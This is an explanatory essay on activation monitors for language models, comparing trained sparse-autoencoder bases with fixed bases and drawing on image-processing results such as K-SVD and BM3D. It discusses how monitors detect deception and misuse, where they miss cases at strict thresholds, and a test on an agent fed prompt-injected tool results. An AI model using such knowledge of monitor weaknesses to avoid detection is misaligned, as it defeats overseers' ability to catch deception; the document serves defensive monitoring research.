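# Learned and fixed bases for monitoring the internals of AI models

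## What an activation monitor reads, and what a basis is

An activation monitor is a program that reads the internal state of an AI model while the model runs, and raises an alarm when that state indicates a target behaviour such as deception or help with a cyberattack. The models discussed here are large language models, which process text in small pieces called tokens and compute a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google already uses such monitors to detect misuse of Gemini, its main language model. A model's written output is becoming a poorer guide to its workings. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its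 reasoning, and treats this as a reason to inspect activations directly.

A monitor reduces thousands of numbers to one decision, and part of designing it is choosing coordinates for those numbers. The builder can use the model's own coordinates or train a new set of directions on a large sample of activations. Image-processing researchers studied the same choice for decades, comparing transforms defined by a formula with dictionaries trained on example pictures.

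### From a token to an alarm

When a request to a chatbot contains the word "exploit", the model turns that token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the running vector, called the residual stream. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "exploit" depends on all the text before it, so it can differ between a question about a labour dispute and a request for malware. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. For example, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, read the residual stream of the open model Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80, which they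 chose by cross-validation.

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, sums the products, and adds an offset b. The resulting score is w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights. To train the probe, researchers run the model on texts labeled harmful or harmless, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups.

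A monitor scores each token in a conversation and must pool those scores into one. Averaging can hide a single high score. If a ten-token prompt scores −2 on nine tokens and +4 on one, the mean is −1.4 and the maximum is 4, so with a threshold of zero, only a monitor that takes the maximum would flag the prompt. But taking the maximum can cause false alarms on long harmless documents, since every extra token is another chance for a stray high score. The better choice depends on the target. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to find conversations in which a model's reply could lead to serious harm, and did best with pooling that takes every token into account. Kramár and colleagues were looking for cyberattack requests that may fill only a small part of a very long prompt, and got better results there by keeping only the highest-scoring token or short window.

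If the pooled score exceeds the threshold, the system can block the reply or send the conversation to a slower and more expensive reviewer, often another language model. Computing the score adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers with similar accuracy.

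### Two ways to measure a monitor

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of bad cases that a monitor catches at one threshold. The tester sets that threshold so that a fixed share of harmless cases, say 1%, raises alarms.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds at once. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability. If S⁺ is the score of a random bad case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one, then

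AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Because the formula contains no threshold, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the threshold used in practice. If eight of 100 harmless cases score above every bad case and the other 92 score below every bad case, the AUROC is 0.92. But a 5% false-positive rate allows only five false alarms, so the threshold has to be above at least three of those eight harmless cases. It is then above every bad case too, so recall is zero.

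Something close to this happened in one of Gao's tests, on an AI agent that reads tool results with malicious instructions planted in them. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance and so labels the test as too small. Repetition is part of the problem, because a 5% false-alarm rate per check grows to 40% over ten independent checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). But even without repetition, a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases at a strict threshold. The preferred probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive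 rate. The best language model they compared it with caught 55%. Ranking two bases by AUROC alone may therefore give the wrong order for the threshold that matters.

### Bases, dictionaries and sparse codes

Strictly, a basis is a set of directions that can be combined to form every vector in the space in exactly one way. A basis of the plane, for example, has exactly two directions. Signal processing has long used larger sets as well, and "basis" here includes them. In *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling*, Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad call the elementary signals atoms and a set of them a dictionary. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the signal has dimensions.

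Three atoms in the plane are enough to show what changes. Let

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.6, 0.8),

each of length one, and let the activation be x = (1.2, 1.6).

Analysis describes x by its inner product with each atom. This is 1.2 for a, 1.6 for b, and 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0 for c. All three readings are well above zero.

Synthesis describes x as a weighted sum of atoms. Here x equals 2c, but it also equals 1.2a + 1.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b + c, and infinitely many other combinations. Sparse coding chooses among them by minimising a penalty that favours few non-zero weights. A common penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 2.0, 2.8 and 2.4 for the three combinations above. Of all the combinations, 2c has the smallest penalty, so the sparse code of x is (0, 0, 2).

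Suppose that a marks instructions for an attack, that c marks French text, and that the alarm goes off when the reading on a exceeds 1. Analysis gives a reading of 1.2, which sets off a false alarm, while the sparse code gives zero. Elad, Milanfar and Rubinstein (2007), in *Analysis versus synthesis in signal priors*, proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the dictionary is square and invertible, but that in general they differ when it is overcomplete. A drawback of synthesis is that the weight on a depends on every other atom in the dictionary, whereas the inner product with a depends on a alone. If c is deleted from the dictionary, the only way to write the activation is 1.2a + 1.6b, so the weight on a jumps from zero to 1.2 although the activation has not changed.

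Sparse coding also makes mistakes. If a and b are both present, x is (1, 1), and the coefficients in the correct description, a + b, sum to 2. But 0.25a + 1.25c gives the same vector with coefficients that sum to 1.5, so the sparse code leaves out b and reports c, which is absent. Elad and colleagues warn of this kind of error. When only a few atoms represent each signal, choosing one wrong atom can lead to choosing others to compensate, whereas analysis spreads the description over all atoms. Analysis recovered signals better than sparse coding in some of their simulations.

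### Superposition

The usual candidates for a model's own coordinates are its neurons, the hidden units inside its MLPs. Each neuron computes one number per token and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). An MLP's output is thus already a synthesis, with the neurons' fixed vectors as atoms. Neurons can be hard to read because many appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they fire on unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

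The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks and left open how far it applies to real ones. The three atoms above are a small example, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a similar one, with three colours in two dimensions. The arrangement works as long as few features are active together. When more are active, they can be misread, as a + b was above.

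According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Signs of deception fit both descriptions, because they are presumably rare in ordinary text and critical for safety. Whether a feature gets a clean direction in training depends on whether interference hurts the model's own performance, not on whether an overseer would find the feature useful.

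Superposition is a bigger problem for reading single coordinates than for probes, since a probe can point in any direction. With w = (0.8, −0.6), the score on c is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the score on a is still 0.8. Training a probe on labelled examples of attacks and of French text would push it towards such a direction without any dictionary. The superposition hypothesis is also in dispute again. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model behind the most famous examples. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026) argues in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger language models need more neurons per token, even if a smaller share of them.

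### How much training each basis needs

The candidates differ mainly in what sets their directions.

| Basis | What sets the directions | Fitting after the model is finished | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine or wavelet transform | A formula | None | Usually one per dimension |
| Random directions | A random-number generator | None | Any |
| Raw coordinates | The model's design and training | None | One per dimension |
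| Neurons | The model's design and training | None | Usually more than the residual stream has dimensions |
| Principal components | The covariance of a sample of activations | One matrix calculation | At most one per dimension, all orthogonal |
| Sparse autoencoder | Gradient descent on a large sample of activations | Long | Often many times the number of dimensions |

A basis defined by a formula works well only when the data fit its assumptions. The cosine transform suits signals that vary smoothly from one sample to the next, as pixels mostly do. Rubinstein and colleagues note that for patches of natural images it comes close to principal components, the orthogonal directions that minimise squared error on the data, so fitting a basis to those patches gained little. Neighbouring numbers in an activation have no comparable order, so a formula has less structure to exploit. Random directions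 assume nothing about the data, which makes them a good control. If a monitor built on them does as well as one built on a trained dictionary, training the dictionary did not help.

Neurons are learned during the model's original training, and Shone and Dunlap stress that they need no additional training or labels. The neurons to watch must still be chosen, and Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose them.

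A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual learned dictionary for language models. It approximates an activation as a bias plus a weighted sum of a few atoms, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, and a direction dᵢ together with its activation value fᵢ(x) is called a feature. Image researchers trained their dictionaries with algorithms such as K-SVD and solved a small optimisation problem for each signal. An SAE replaces that optimisation with a single step, its encoder. For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. In the three-atom example, adding a bias of −1.6 to the inner products 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 gives −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so only c has a non-zero value after the negative result is set to zero. That value is too small, but multiplying the encoder's weights and biases by five restores the correct 2.0. The encoder is in effect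 an analysis step with a cut-off, and its output is then used for synthesis. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

A probe is a learned classifier that can use either a fixed or a learned basis. The Gemini and Llama monitors described above use classifiers trained on raw activations, so they count as monitors on a fixed basis.

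### What training the basis could add

Gao points out that an activation is a fixed function of what the model has read, so it contains no information that the full input lacks. Similarly, an SAE's features are a function of the activation, so they cannot add information to it. They also omit the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the SAE's approximation leaves out.

Changing coordinates does not by itself help a linear probe. If z = Bx for an invertible matrix B, as with a cosine transform or a full set of principal components, then the score w·x equals v·z for v = (B⁻¹)ᵀw. Every linear probe on one set of coordinates therefore has an equivalent on the other that gives the same scores. When labels are few, training may find probes that are not equivalent, but the best available probe is the same. Adding inner products with any number of extra atoms does not expand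 the set of possible probes either, because a weighted sum of them is still a linear function of x.

Any gain from a learned dictionary must therefore come from somewhere else. The encoder's cut-off makes the code non-linear, so a monitor that reads the code can use decision rules that no linear probe on x can express. A sparse code might also let a classifier learn from fewer labels. And if single features have meanings that people can recognise, an overseer could find a behaviour that nobody had thought to label, or explain an alarm. The drawbacks are the resources needed for training, the reconstruction error, and the chance that a second training run produces different atoms and, as with the deletion of c, different readings of the same activation. The question is what training the basis adds to a monitor, and whether that outweighs these drawbacks.

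## Where trained dictionaries beat analytic transforms in image processing

### Why fitting a basis to pixels gained little

The oldest way to fit a basis to data is the Karhunen-Loève transform, which is signal processing's name for principal components. It uses the eigenvectors of the signals' estimated covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. No other K fixed directions approximate those signals with a smaller average squared error than the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so a basis defined by a formula can at best match them on that measure.

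For pixels, fitted and fixed bases perform almost equally well. In 1974 Ahmed, Natarajan and Rao introduced the discrete cosine transform, whose atoms are sampled cosine waves. Up to scale, atom k has the value cos(πk(j + ½)/N) at position j of N, counting from zero. If three pixels in a row each have variance 1, and pixels d steps apart have correlation ρᵈ with ρ = 0.95, then the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix Σ is (0.574, 0.584, 0.574). The first cosine atom is (0.577, 0.577, 0.577). The fitted eigenvector captures 95.617% of the variance and the cosine atom 95.611%.

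The same holds for longer rows. Σ has the same eigenvectors as its inverse, which has a simple form in this model. Multiplied by 1 − ρ², the inverse has 1 + ρ² along the diagonal (except for a 1 at each end), −ρ beside the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. As ρ approaches 1, these entries approach 2, 1 and −1, so multiplying a row of pixels by the matrix sums the differences between each pixel and its immediate neighbours. The eigenvectors of this limiting matrix are the cosine atoms, so training can improve on them less as the correlation between neighbouring pixels gets stronger.

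The fitted transform also takes more computation to apply. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that it has no regular structure, whereas the cosine transform has a fast algorithm. JPEG applies the cosine transform to 8×8-pixel patches, and Elad (2013) explains that this works because a few low-frequency components dominate in typical patches.

The near-tie between the fitted and cosine bases depends on pixels being ordered and having consistent signs. If the middle pixel in the example changes sign, the matching entry in the fitted direction changes sign too, and the direction still captures 95.6% of the variance. The flat cosine atom then captures 11%, and the best of the three cosine atoms captures 86%. Activations generally lack both properties, so the near-tie may not carry over to them.

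### From principal components to sparse codes

Principal components describe every signal with the same K directions. Rubinstein and colleagues note that this suits Gaussian data, which the mean and covariance describe completely. But in photographs, one patch may contain a vertical edge and the next a diagonal one, so each patch needs only a few atoms, though which few varies between patches. If the choice of atoms can vary this way, a dictionary can usefully have more atoms than a patch has pixels, and training can pick up structure that is not in the covariance matrix.

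In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained such a dictionary on small patches of natural photographs. As Aharon, Elad and colleagues set out in *K-SVD*, the method looks for a dictionary D and coefficients xᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖yᵢ − Dxᵢ‖² + λ‖xᵢ‖₁ ),

where yᵢ is a patch, the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The procedure alternates between adjusting the coefficients and taking a small step on the atoms. It must also keep the atoms at a controlled length. Otherwise training could double every atom and halve every coefficient, which lowers the penalty without improving the description.

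The trained atoms looked like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex, the patterns of light to which those cells respond. Rubinstein and colleagues write that researchers had previously explained these patterns only weakly, using a family of analytic atoms called Gabor filters. The experiment showed that training for sparsity can produce atoms with a recognisable meaning, but it did not test whether those atoms did any job better than atoms defined by a formula. Sparse autoencoders have a similar objective, and part of their appeal is the hope that their atoms will also be meaningful.

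### K-SVD step by step

Most of the evidence that training improves performance comes from K-SVD, a faster training algorithm. It tries to minimise ‖Y − DX‖² by alternating between two steps, where the columns of Y are the training patches, D is the dictionary, and the columns of X are the patches' coefficients. Each patch can use at most T atoms.

Sparse coding keeps the dictionary fixed and finds coefficients for each patch. An exact search for the best few atoms is impractical, so Aharon and colleagues mostly use orthogonal matching pursuit. The algorithm picks the atom whose inner product with the unexplained part of the patch is largest in absolute value. It then refits the weights of all atoms chosen so far by least squares, subtracts the result from the patch, and repeats.

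The three atoms from the previous section, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), show both the speed and the weakness of the pursuit. For the signal (1.2, 1.6), c has the largest inner product, so the pursuit picks it with weight 2 and finishes in one step. For (1, 1), which is a + b, the inner products with a, b and c are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the pursuit picks c first. That leaves (0.16, −0.12), which a matches best, and refitting gives 0.25a + 1.25c. Minimising the sum of absolute weights gave the same wrong answer.

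The dictionary update then improves one atom at a time. For each atom, the algorithm collects the patches that use it, subtracts the contributions of all their other atoms, and puts the remainders in the columns of a matrix E. It then finds a new atom d and a row of weights w that minimise ‖E − dw‖². The product dw is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its columns are multiples of d. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, directly gives the best rank-one approximation to E, and also gives the algorithm its name.

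Suppose that two patches of two pixels use the atom (1, 0), and that the remainders are (3, 4) and (6, 8). With the old atom, the best weights are 3 and 6, which leave a squared error of 4² + 8² = 80. Both remainders are multiples of (0.6, 0.8), so the update makes that the new atom and sets the weights to 5 and 10, which reduces the error to zero. Real remainders are not all exact multiples of one direction, so the update finds the direction that gives the smallest total squared error.

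Lebrun and Leclaire explain in *An Implementation and Detailed Analysis of the K-SVD Image Denoising Algorithm* (2012) that updating each atom from only the patches that already use it lowers the error without adding non-zero weights. Each update also uses the weights revised by earlier updates. When Aharon and colleagues instead updated all atoms from the same old weights, the result was worse and typically took more than four times as many iterations.

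K-SVD can still get stuck in a local minimum, where neither step improves the dictionary although a better one exists. Aharon and colleagues reduce the risk by replacing rarely used atoms, and one of any two nearly identical atoms, with the training patch the dictionary represents worst. The algorithm is also limited to short signals. Elad (2006), in *Denoising and Beyond via Learned Dictionaries and Sparse Representations*, calls it reasonable for signals with 10 to 400 dimensions, whereas a typical activation has several thousand.

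### Early results on faces

Aharon and colleagues trained a dictionary of 441 atoms on 11,000 patches of 8×8 pixels from photographs of faces. They compared it with two analytic dictionaries of the same size, one made of cosine waves and one of Haar wavelets, which are simple step functions. The test image was a face they did not use in training.

In one test, pixels were deleted at random and filled in from sparse codes of the remaining pixels. With half the pixels missing, the root-mean-square error was 0.029 for the trained dictionary, 0.038 for the cosine dictionary and 0.071 for the Haar dictionary, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With 70% missing, the errors were 0.056, 0.063 and 0.098. The trained dictionary's error was 23% lower than the cosine dictionary's with half the pixels missing and 12% lower with 70% missing.

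The other test was compression, which they scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), defined as 10·log₁₀(squared maximum brightness / mean squared error) and measured in decibels (dB). A gain of 1 dB means about 21% less squared error. At roughly 0.7 bits per pixel, the trained dictionary reached 34.16 dB, the overcomplete cosine dictionary 32.40 dB, and the ordinary cosine transform, with only 64 atoms, 32.39 dB. Adding more cosine atoms therefore gained almost nothing, but training a dictionary with the same number of atoms as the overcomplete one cut the squared error by a third. The advantage was largest below 1.5 bits per pixel, where each patch can use only a few atoms. The test used only one face, so the result is better read as a demonstration than as a measurement of the typical gain.

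### Denoising: the training data decide the result

Elad and Aharon (2006) made a more informative comparison in *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*. They added Gaussian noise to standard test photographs and tried to recover the originals with three dictionaries, each with 256 atoms of 8×8 pixels. The first was an overcomplete cosine dictionary. They trained the other two with K-SVD, the second on 100,000 patches from clean photographs unrelated to the test images and the third on patches of the noisy image itself. Training for the third started from the cosine atoms and ran for ten iterations.

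The rest of the procedure was the same for all three dictionaries, so any difference in quality came from the dictionary. For each overlapping patch, orthogonal matching pursuit added atoms until the remaining error was about as large as the expected noise. Each output pixel was then an average over all the patches containing it, with a small contribution from the original noisy pixel.

At the lower noise levels, the cosine dictionary averaged 34.45 dB. The dictionary trained on general photographs did about as well, so 180 iterations of K-SVD did not improve the average. The dictionary trained on the noisy image averaged 34.86 dB, which is 9% less squared error than with cosines. It also beat the 34.62 dB average of a leading analytic method of the time, by Portilla and colleagues, which combines oriented wavelets with a statistical model of their coefficients.

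K-SVD can learn a useful dictionary from the noisy image itself because it fits each atom to many patches at once. The rank-one fit reinforces edges and textures that recur across patches, while independent noise tends to average out. The benefit was clearest on "Barbara", a photograph with fine, repetitive textures, where the dictionary trained on the noisy image clearly outperformed the one trained on general photographs.

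The gain disappeared under heavy noise. *Multiscale Sparse Image Representation with Learned Dictionaries* (Mairal, Sapiro and Elad, 2007) lists the original K-SVD results for five of the images beside those of the wavelet method. The averages over the five are below, with noise given as a standard deviation on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Noise | Wavelet method (dB) | K-SVD trained on the noisy image (dB) | Difference (dB) |
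|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.84 | 38.21 | +0.37 |
| 10 | 34.47 | 34.76 | +0.29 |
| 15 | 32.57 | 32.87 | +0.30 |
| 20 | 31.21 | 31.52 | +0.31 |
| 25 | 30.16 | 30.42 | +0.26 |
| 50 | 26.93 | 26.66 | −0.27 |
| 100 | 23.95 | 22.92 | −1.03 |

The results behind these averages varied by image. At a noise level of 20, K-SVD was 0.81 dB ahead on a picture of a house and 0.51 dB ahead on "Barbara", but 0.28 dB behind on the portrait "Lena". Elad and Aharon caution that the results under heavy noise are hard to interpret, because cutting off brightness values below 0 or above 255 makes the noise non-Gaussian.

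Small patches were part of the problem under heavy noise. An 8×8 patch contains little evidence about the image when the noise is strong, whereas wavelets also describe larger areas. Mairal and colleagues first tried training 1,024 atoms on 16×16 patches, but saw no significant difference from 256 atoms on 8×8 patches. They then designed the dictionary to include atoms of two sizes. With 20×20 patches, this version averaged 27.67 dB at a noise level of 50, which is 0.74 dB above the wavelet method, and at 100 it was only 0.16 dB behind. Some of the improvement came from other refinements, but these alone reached only 27.03 dB at a noise level of 50. Training had not produced the multiscale structure that wavelets have by design, so the researchers had to add it, which made the coding step about 20 times slower on one image.

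K-SVD's time at the top was short. According to *Deep K-SVD Denoising* (2019), BM3D and many other methods later surpassed it.

### Compressing passport photographs

A dictionary trained on general photographs, which vary widely, did no better than cosines. Bryt and Elad (2008), in *Compression of facial images using the K-SVD algorithm*, chose a much narrower class, identity photographs of 358×441 pixels taken against a plain background. They wanted to store each one in a few hundred bytes, less than 1/200 of its raw size.

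Their program first aligns the photographs by finding features such as the eyes, nose and mouth and warping each image to put them in standard positions. It then halves the width and height and cuts the result into patches of 15×15 pixels. A given patch now shows the same part of every face, so each position can have its own dictionary. They used K-SVD to train 512 atoms per position on 4,415 photographs. The atoms in each dictionary look like variations on one part of the face, such as the left eye or the right nostril.

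To compress a new face, the program records which atoms each patch uses and their weights. Each atom's index takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ = 512, and its weight takes 7, so a 630-byte file has room for only about two atoms per patch on average. Smooth background needs fewer, which leaves more for hair, eyes and mouth.

On 100 other photographs, K-SVD gave better quality than JPEG, JPEG2000 (a standard based on wavelets), principal components and an earlier method designed for faces. Its advantage was greatest between 300 and 1,000 bytes. The comparison with JPEG2000 does not isolate the effect of the dictionary, because the K-SVD method also gains from aligning the images and from handling only faces. The scoring also favoured K-SVD, because JPEG2000 files carry a header of about 220 bytes, more than half of a 400-byte file, although Bryt and Elad also plot a curve without it. They measured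 quality on the aligned images, which favoured K-SVD further by leaving out the 0.2 to 0.4 dB lost in warping.

Principal components are a fairer comparison for K-SVD because they are also fitted to the data. Bryt and Elad built the principal-component version themselves, with the same alignment and a separately fitted basis for each position. They describe it as generally performing very well, but K-SVD performed better. The principal-component version had one orthogonal direction per pixel and always used the leading ones, whereas K-SVD had more atoms and could choose among them. On aligned faces, then, sparse coding with a trained overcomplete dictionary improved on simply fitting a basis to the data.

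Training took 100 hours on an ordinary PC of the time, and the sender and receiver each had to store just under 20 megabytes of dictionaries and related tables.

Because the system is specialised, its atoms no longer fit if the program misplaces the eyes or the picture is not a face. Bryt and Elad's compressor can detect such failures because it still has the original. It can decompress its own output, measure the PSNR, and compare it with the value expected for a file of that size. If the result falls below a threshold, the program can switch to JPEG2000, which is weaker on aligned faces but does not depend on alignment, or ask a person to mark the features by hand.

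A monitor that reads a sparse autoencoder could make a similar check, since it has the original activation and can measure the reconstruction error. If the error is large, the monitor could fall back on a probe that reads raw activations. In compression a small error is the goal, but a monitor can still give the wrong verdict when the error is small.

### The conditions behind the wins

The clearest pattern in these results is that training helped when the signals were of a narrow kind. K-SVD did about as well as cosines when one dictionary had to serve all photographs, and better when it was trained for one noisy image or for left eyes. Elad likewise describes a dictionary trained on a general database as about 0.5 to 1 dB below the best methods, and training on the corrupted image as much better. Elad and Aharon concluded that a single dictionary could serve all images reasonably well,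 but that the best performance would need several, with the program switching between them according to content. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text resembles the general dictionary. If the comparison carries over, one trained on the kind of text that a monitor will read, such as computer code or an agent's tool calls, is more likely to be worth training.

The successful dictionaries were also trained on plenty of representative examples. A single 256×256-pixel image contains 62,001 overlapping 8×8 patches, and these are the same patches the program has to clean. Faces were harder because the program had to handle people who were not in the training photographs. For images compressed to 630 bytes, Bryt and Elad show a good and a bad reconstruction from the training photographs, with root-mean-square errors of 4.0 and 5.9, and a good and a bad one from the test photographs, with errors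 of 5.3 and 11.2.

Sparse combinations of atoms reduced the number of examples needed. The earlier face method replaced each patch with the closest entry in a list of stored patches. Bryt and Elad calculate that at 500 bytes per image, the list would have 88 entries for 8×8 patches but about 24,000 for 12×12 patches, and 24,000 is too many to learn from 6,000 photographs. A dictionary of 512 atoms offers about 131,000 pairs, and the weights in each pair can also vary. For a monitor, ordinary activations are easy to collect in bulk, but a sample may contain few cases of deception, and a dictionary's atoms reflect its training data.

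Finally, the training objective was close to the task. K-SVD minimises squared error with a limited number of atoms. Compression has almost the same objective, but limits bits instead of atoms. The match is even closer in denoising, where Elad and Aharon treat the clean image, the sparse codes and the dictionary as unknowns in a single formula and minimise over all three. *Deep K-SVD Denoising* still improved performance greatly by training more directly for the task. It kept the algorithm's sequence of steps but used supervised training to tune its parameters against the intended output.

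Detection is further from reconstruction than either of these tasks. Suppose the direction that distinguishes deceptive from honest replies carries 0.1% of the squared length of a typical activation. A dictionary could drop this direction, and with it all the information needed for monitoring, while losing only 0.1% of the squared length in reconstruction. A linear probe on raw activations is trained on labelled examples to do the classification itself, so on this condition the probe resembles the successful image dictionaries and the sparse autoencoder does not.

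## Where fixed transforms matched or beat trained methods

The fixed methods that K-SVD beat were overcomplete cosines, Haar wavelets and a denoiser built on oriented wavelets. A fixed method can do worse in such a comparison because its formula describes images badly, because the procedure around the transform is weak, or because nobody tuned it carefully. Image researchers have found ways to correct all three problems, and doing so removed much of the apparent advantage of training.

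### Curvelets: a better formula for edges

In *Curvelets*, Candès and Donoho (1999) showed that an efficient description of edges essentially does not have to adapt to each image. Many researchers in the late 1990s believed that it did, a belief the paper called a "folk-theorem". Candès and Donoho studied idealised images that are smooth except for a jump in brightness across a smooth curve, like the outline of a coin on a table. They asked how fast the squared error falls as the number of atoms m grows, if the m atoms may be chosen separately for each image.

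| Atoms | Squared error with m atoms, up to a constant | Needs the edge's location |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoids | m^(−1/2) | No |
| Wavelets | m^(−1) | No |
| Triangles fitted to the edge | m^(−2) | Yes |
| Curvelets | at most m^(−2)(log m)³ | No |

No dictionary can do substantially better than m^(−2) if the search for atoms is limited. Without a limit, the question is trivial because a dictionary could contain the image itself as an atom. Candès and Donoho therefore fix the order of the atoms and choose only from the first π(m), where π is a polynomial.

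Wavelets do worse because their atoms are roughly square. When each wavelet covers a square of side 2^(−j), the edge crosses about 2^j squares, and each gives a coefficient of about 2^(−j). The N-th largest coefficient is then about 1/N, and the squared coefficients after the m-th add up to about 1/m.

The fitted triangles come from drawing polygons along the outline. Doubling the number of corners adds a ring of thin triangles, each about as wide as the square of its length. Few triangles are needed, but drawing them requires knowing the outline, which is hard to find in a noisy or blurred photograph.

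Curvelets have the same proportions as these triangles but are not fitted to the edge. The transform splits the image into frequency bands, then cuts the band whose details are about 2^(−2s) wide into squares of side 2^(−s). A smooth curve departs from its tangent in proportion to the square of the distance along it, so the edge looks almost straight inside each square, and a few ridgelets can describe it. Ridgelets are atoms that oscillate across a line and stay nearly constant along it. About 2^s squares contain a piece of the edge, and their coefficients are about 2^(−3s/2). The N-th largest coefficient is therefore about N^(−3/2), which gives an error of about m^(−2). The rigorous proof adds the logarithmic factor.

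*Digital Curvelet Transform* (Donoho and Duncan, 1999) estimates that approximating an edge with a squared error of 1/N takes about N wavelets but only about √N curvelets. An error of 1/10,000 would take about 10,000 wavelets or 100 curvelets. The estimate ignores constants and the logarithmic factor, which matters at this size. With m = 100 terms, (log m)³ is about 98, so if all the constants were 1, the curvelet bound would be barely below the wavelet error. At m = 10,000, it would be about 13 times lower. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage only when m is large.

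The transform also works less well in practice than in theory. Rubinstein and colleagues note that digital versions are complicated and produce 2.8 to 7.2 times as many coefficients as there are pixels, which makes them less suitable for compression. The theorem doesn't cover textures, where K-SVD did well. But it shows that a fixed basis can nearly match an adaptive one when its designers know what the signals look like, which is much harder to know for activations.

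### BM3D: fixed transforms and a better procedure

BM3D (block-matching and 3-D filtering) removes image noise with standard transforms rather than ones learned from images. It exploits the fact that a small block of a photograph, such as a stripe on a scarf, often has near-copies elsewhere in the same picture (Dabov, Foi and colleagues, 2007, *Image Denoising by Sparse 3-D Transform-Domain Collaborative Filtering*).

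The program takes a block of the noisy image, searches nearby for blocks with a small squared difference from it, and stacks the matches. It applies a two-dimensional transform to each block and a one-dimensional transform along the stack. It then sets small coefficients to zero and inverts both transforms to get a cleaned version of every block in the stack.

Suppose a texture contributes a coefficient of 4 to each block, the noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 6. In a single block, thresholding usually deletes the texture. In a stack of 16 identical blocks, the transform along the stack can gather the texture into one coefficient of 4 × √16 = 16, which survives the threshold because its noise still has a standard deviation of only 2. The other 15 coefficients contain only noise, and thresholding removes nearly all of it. Inverting the transform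 then gives each block a coefficient of about 4, with a noise standard deviation of about 2/√16 = 0.5.

Real matches differ slightly, so averaging the stack would blur them. The transform along the stack can keep their larger differences. Dabov and colleagues got much worse results when they kept only the average.

Because blocks overlap and can belong to several stacks, most pixels receive many estimates. The program averages them, giving less weight to estimates from stacks that kept many coefficients, since those contain more noise. It then makes a second pass, matching blocks in the cleaned image, where noise interferes less. In this pass, it multiplies each noisy coefficient by B²/(B² + σ²), where B is the corresponding coefficient from the cleaned image and σ² is the noise variance. With σ = 2, the factor is 0.8 for B = 4 and 0.2 for B = 1. The second pass typically adds more than 0.5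 dB.

In *Non-local Sparse Models for Image Restoration* (2009), Mairal, Bach and colleagues compared BM3D with K-SVD on the same 12 photographs. They also tested their own newer trained dictionary, with and without grouping similar patches. The table gives average PSNR in decibels.

| Noise | K-SVD | BM3D | BM3D's lead over K-SVD | Newer dictionary | Newer dictionary with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
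| 5 | 37.42 | 37.62 | 0.20 | 37.66 | 37.67 |
| 10 | 33.62 | 34.00 | 0.38 | 33.98 | 34.06 |
| 15 | 31.58 | 32.05 | 0.47 | 31.99 | 32.12 |
| 20 | 30.18 | 30.73 | 0.55 | 30.60 | 30.78 |
| 25 | 29.10 | 29.72 | 0.62 | 29.52 | 29.74 |
| 50 | 25.61 | 26.38 | 0.77 | 26.18 | 26.57 |
| 100 | 22.10 | 23.25 | 1.15 | 22.62 | 23.39 |

BM3D beat K-SVD at every noise level, and its lead grew with the noise. At a noise level of 25, it led by 0.62 dB, which means about 13% less squared error.

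BM3D was also far faster. On a 1.5 GHz laptop processor, it cleaned a 256×256 image in 4.1 seconds. K-SVD took 9 to 30 minutes to train its dictionary on the same image and another 25 to 120 seconds to apply it. Dabov and colleagues wrote that learned dictionaries "impose a very high computational burden", and expected that using one could improve BM3D but would require much more computation.

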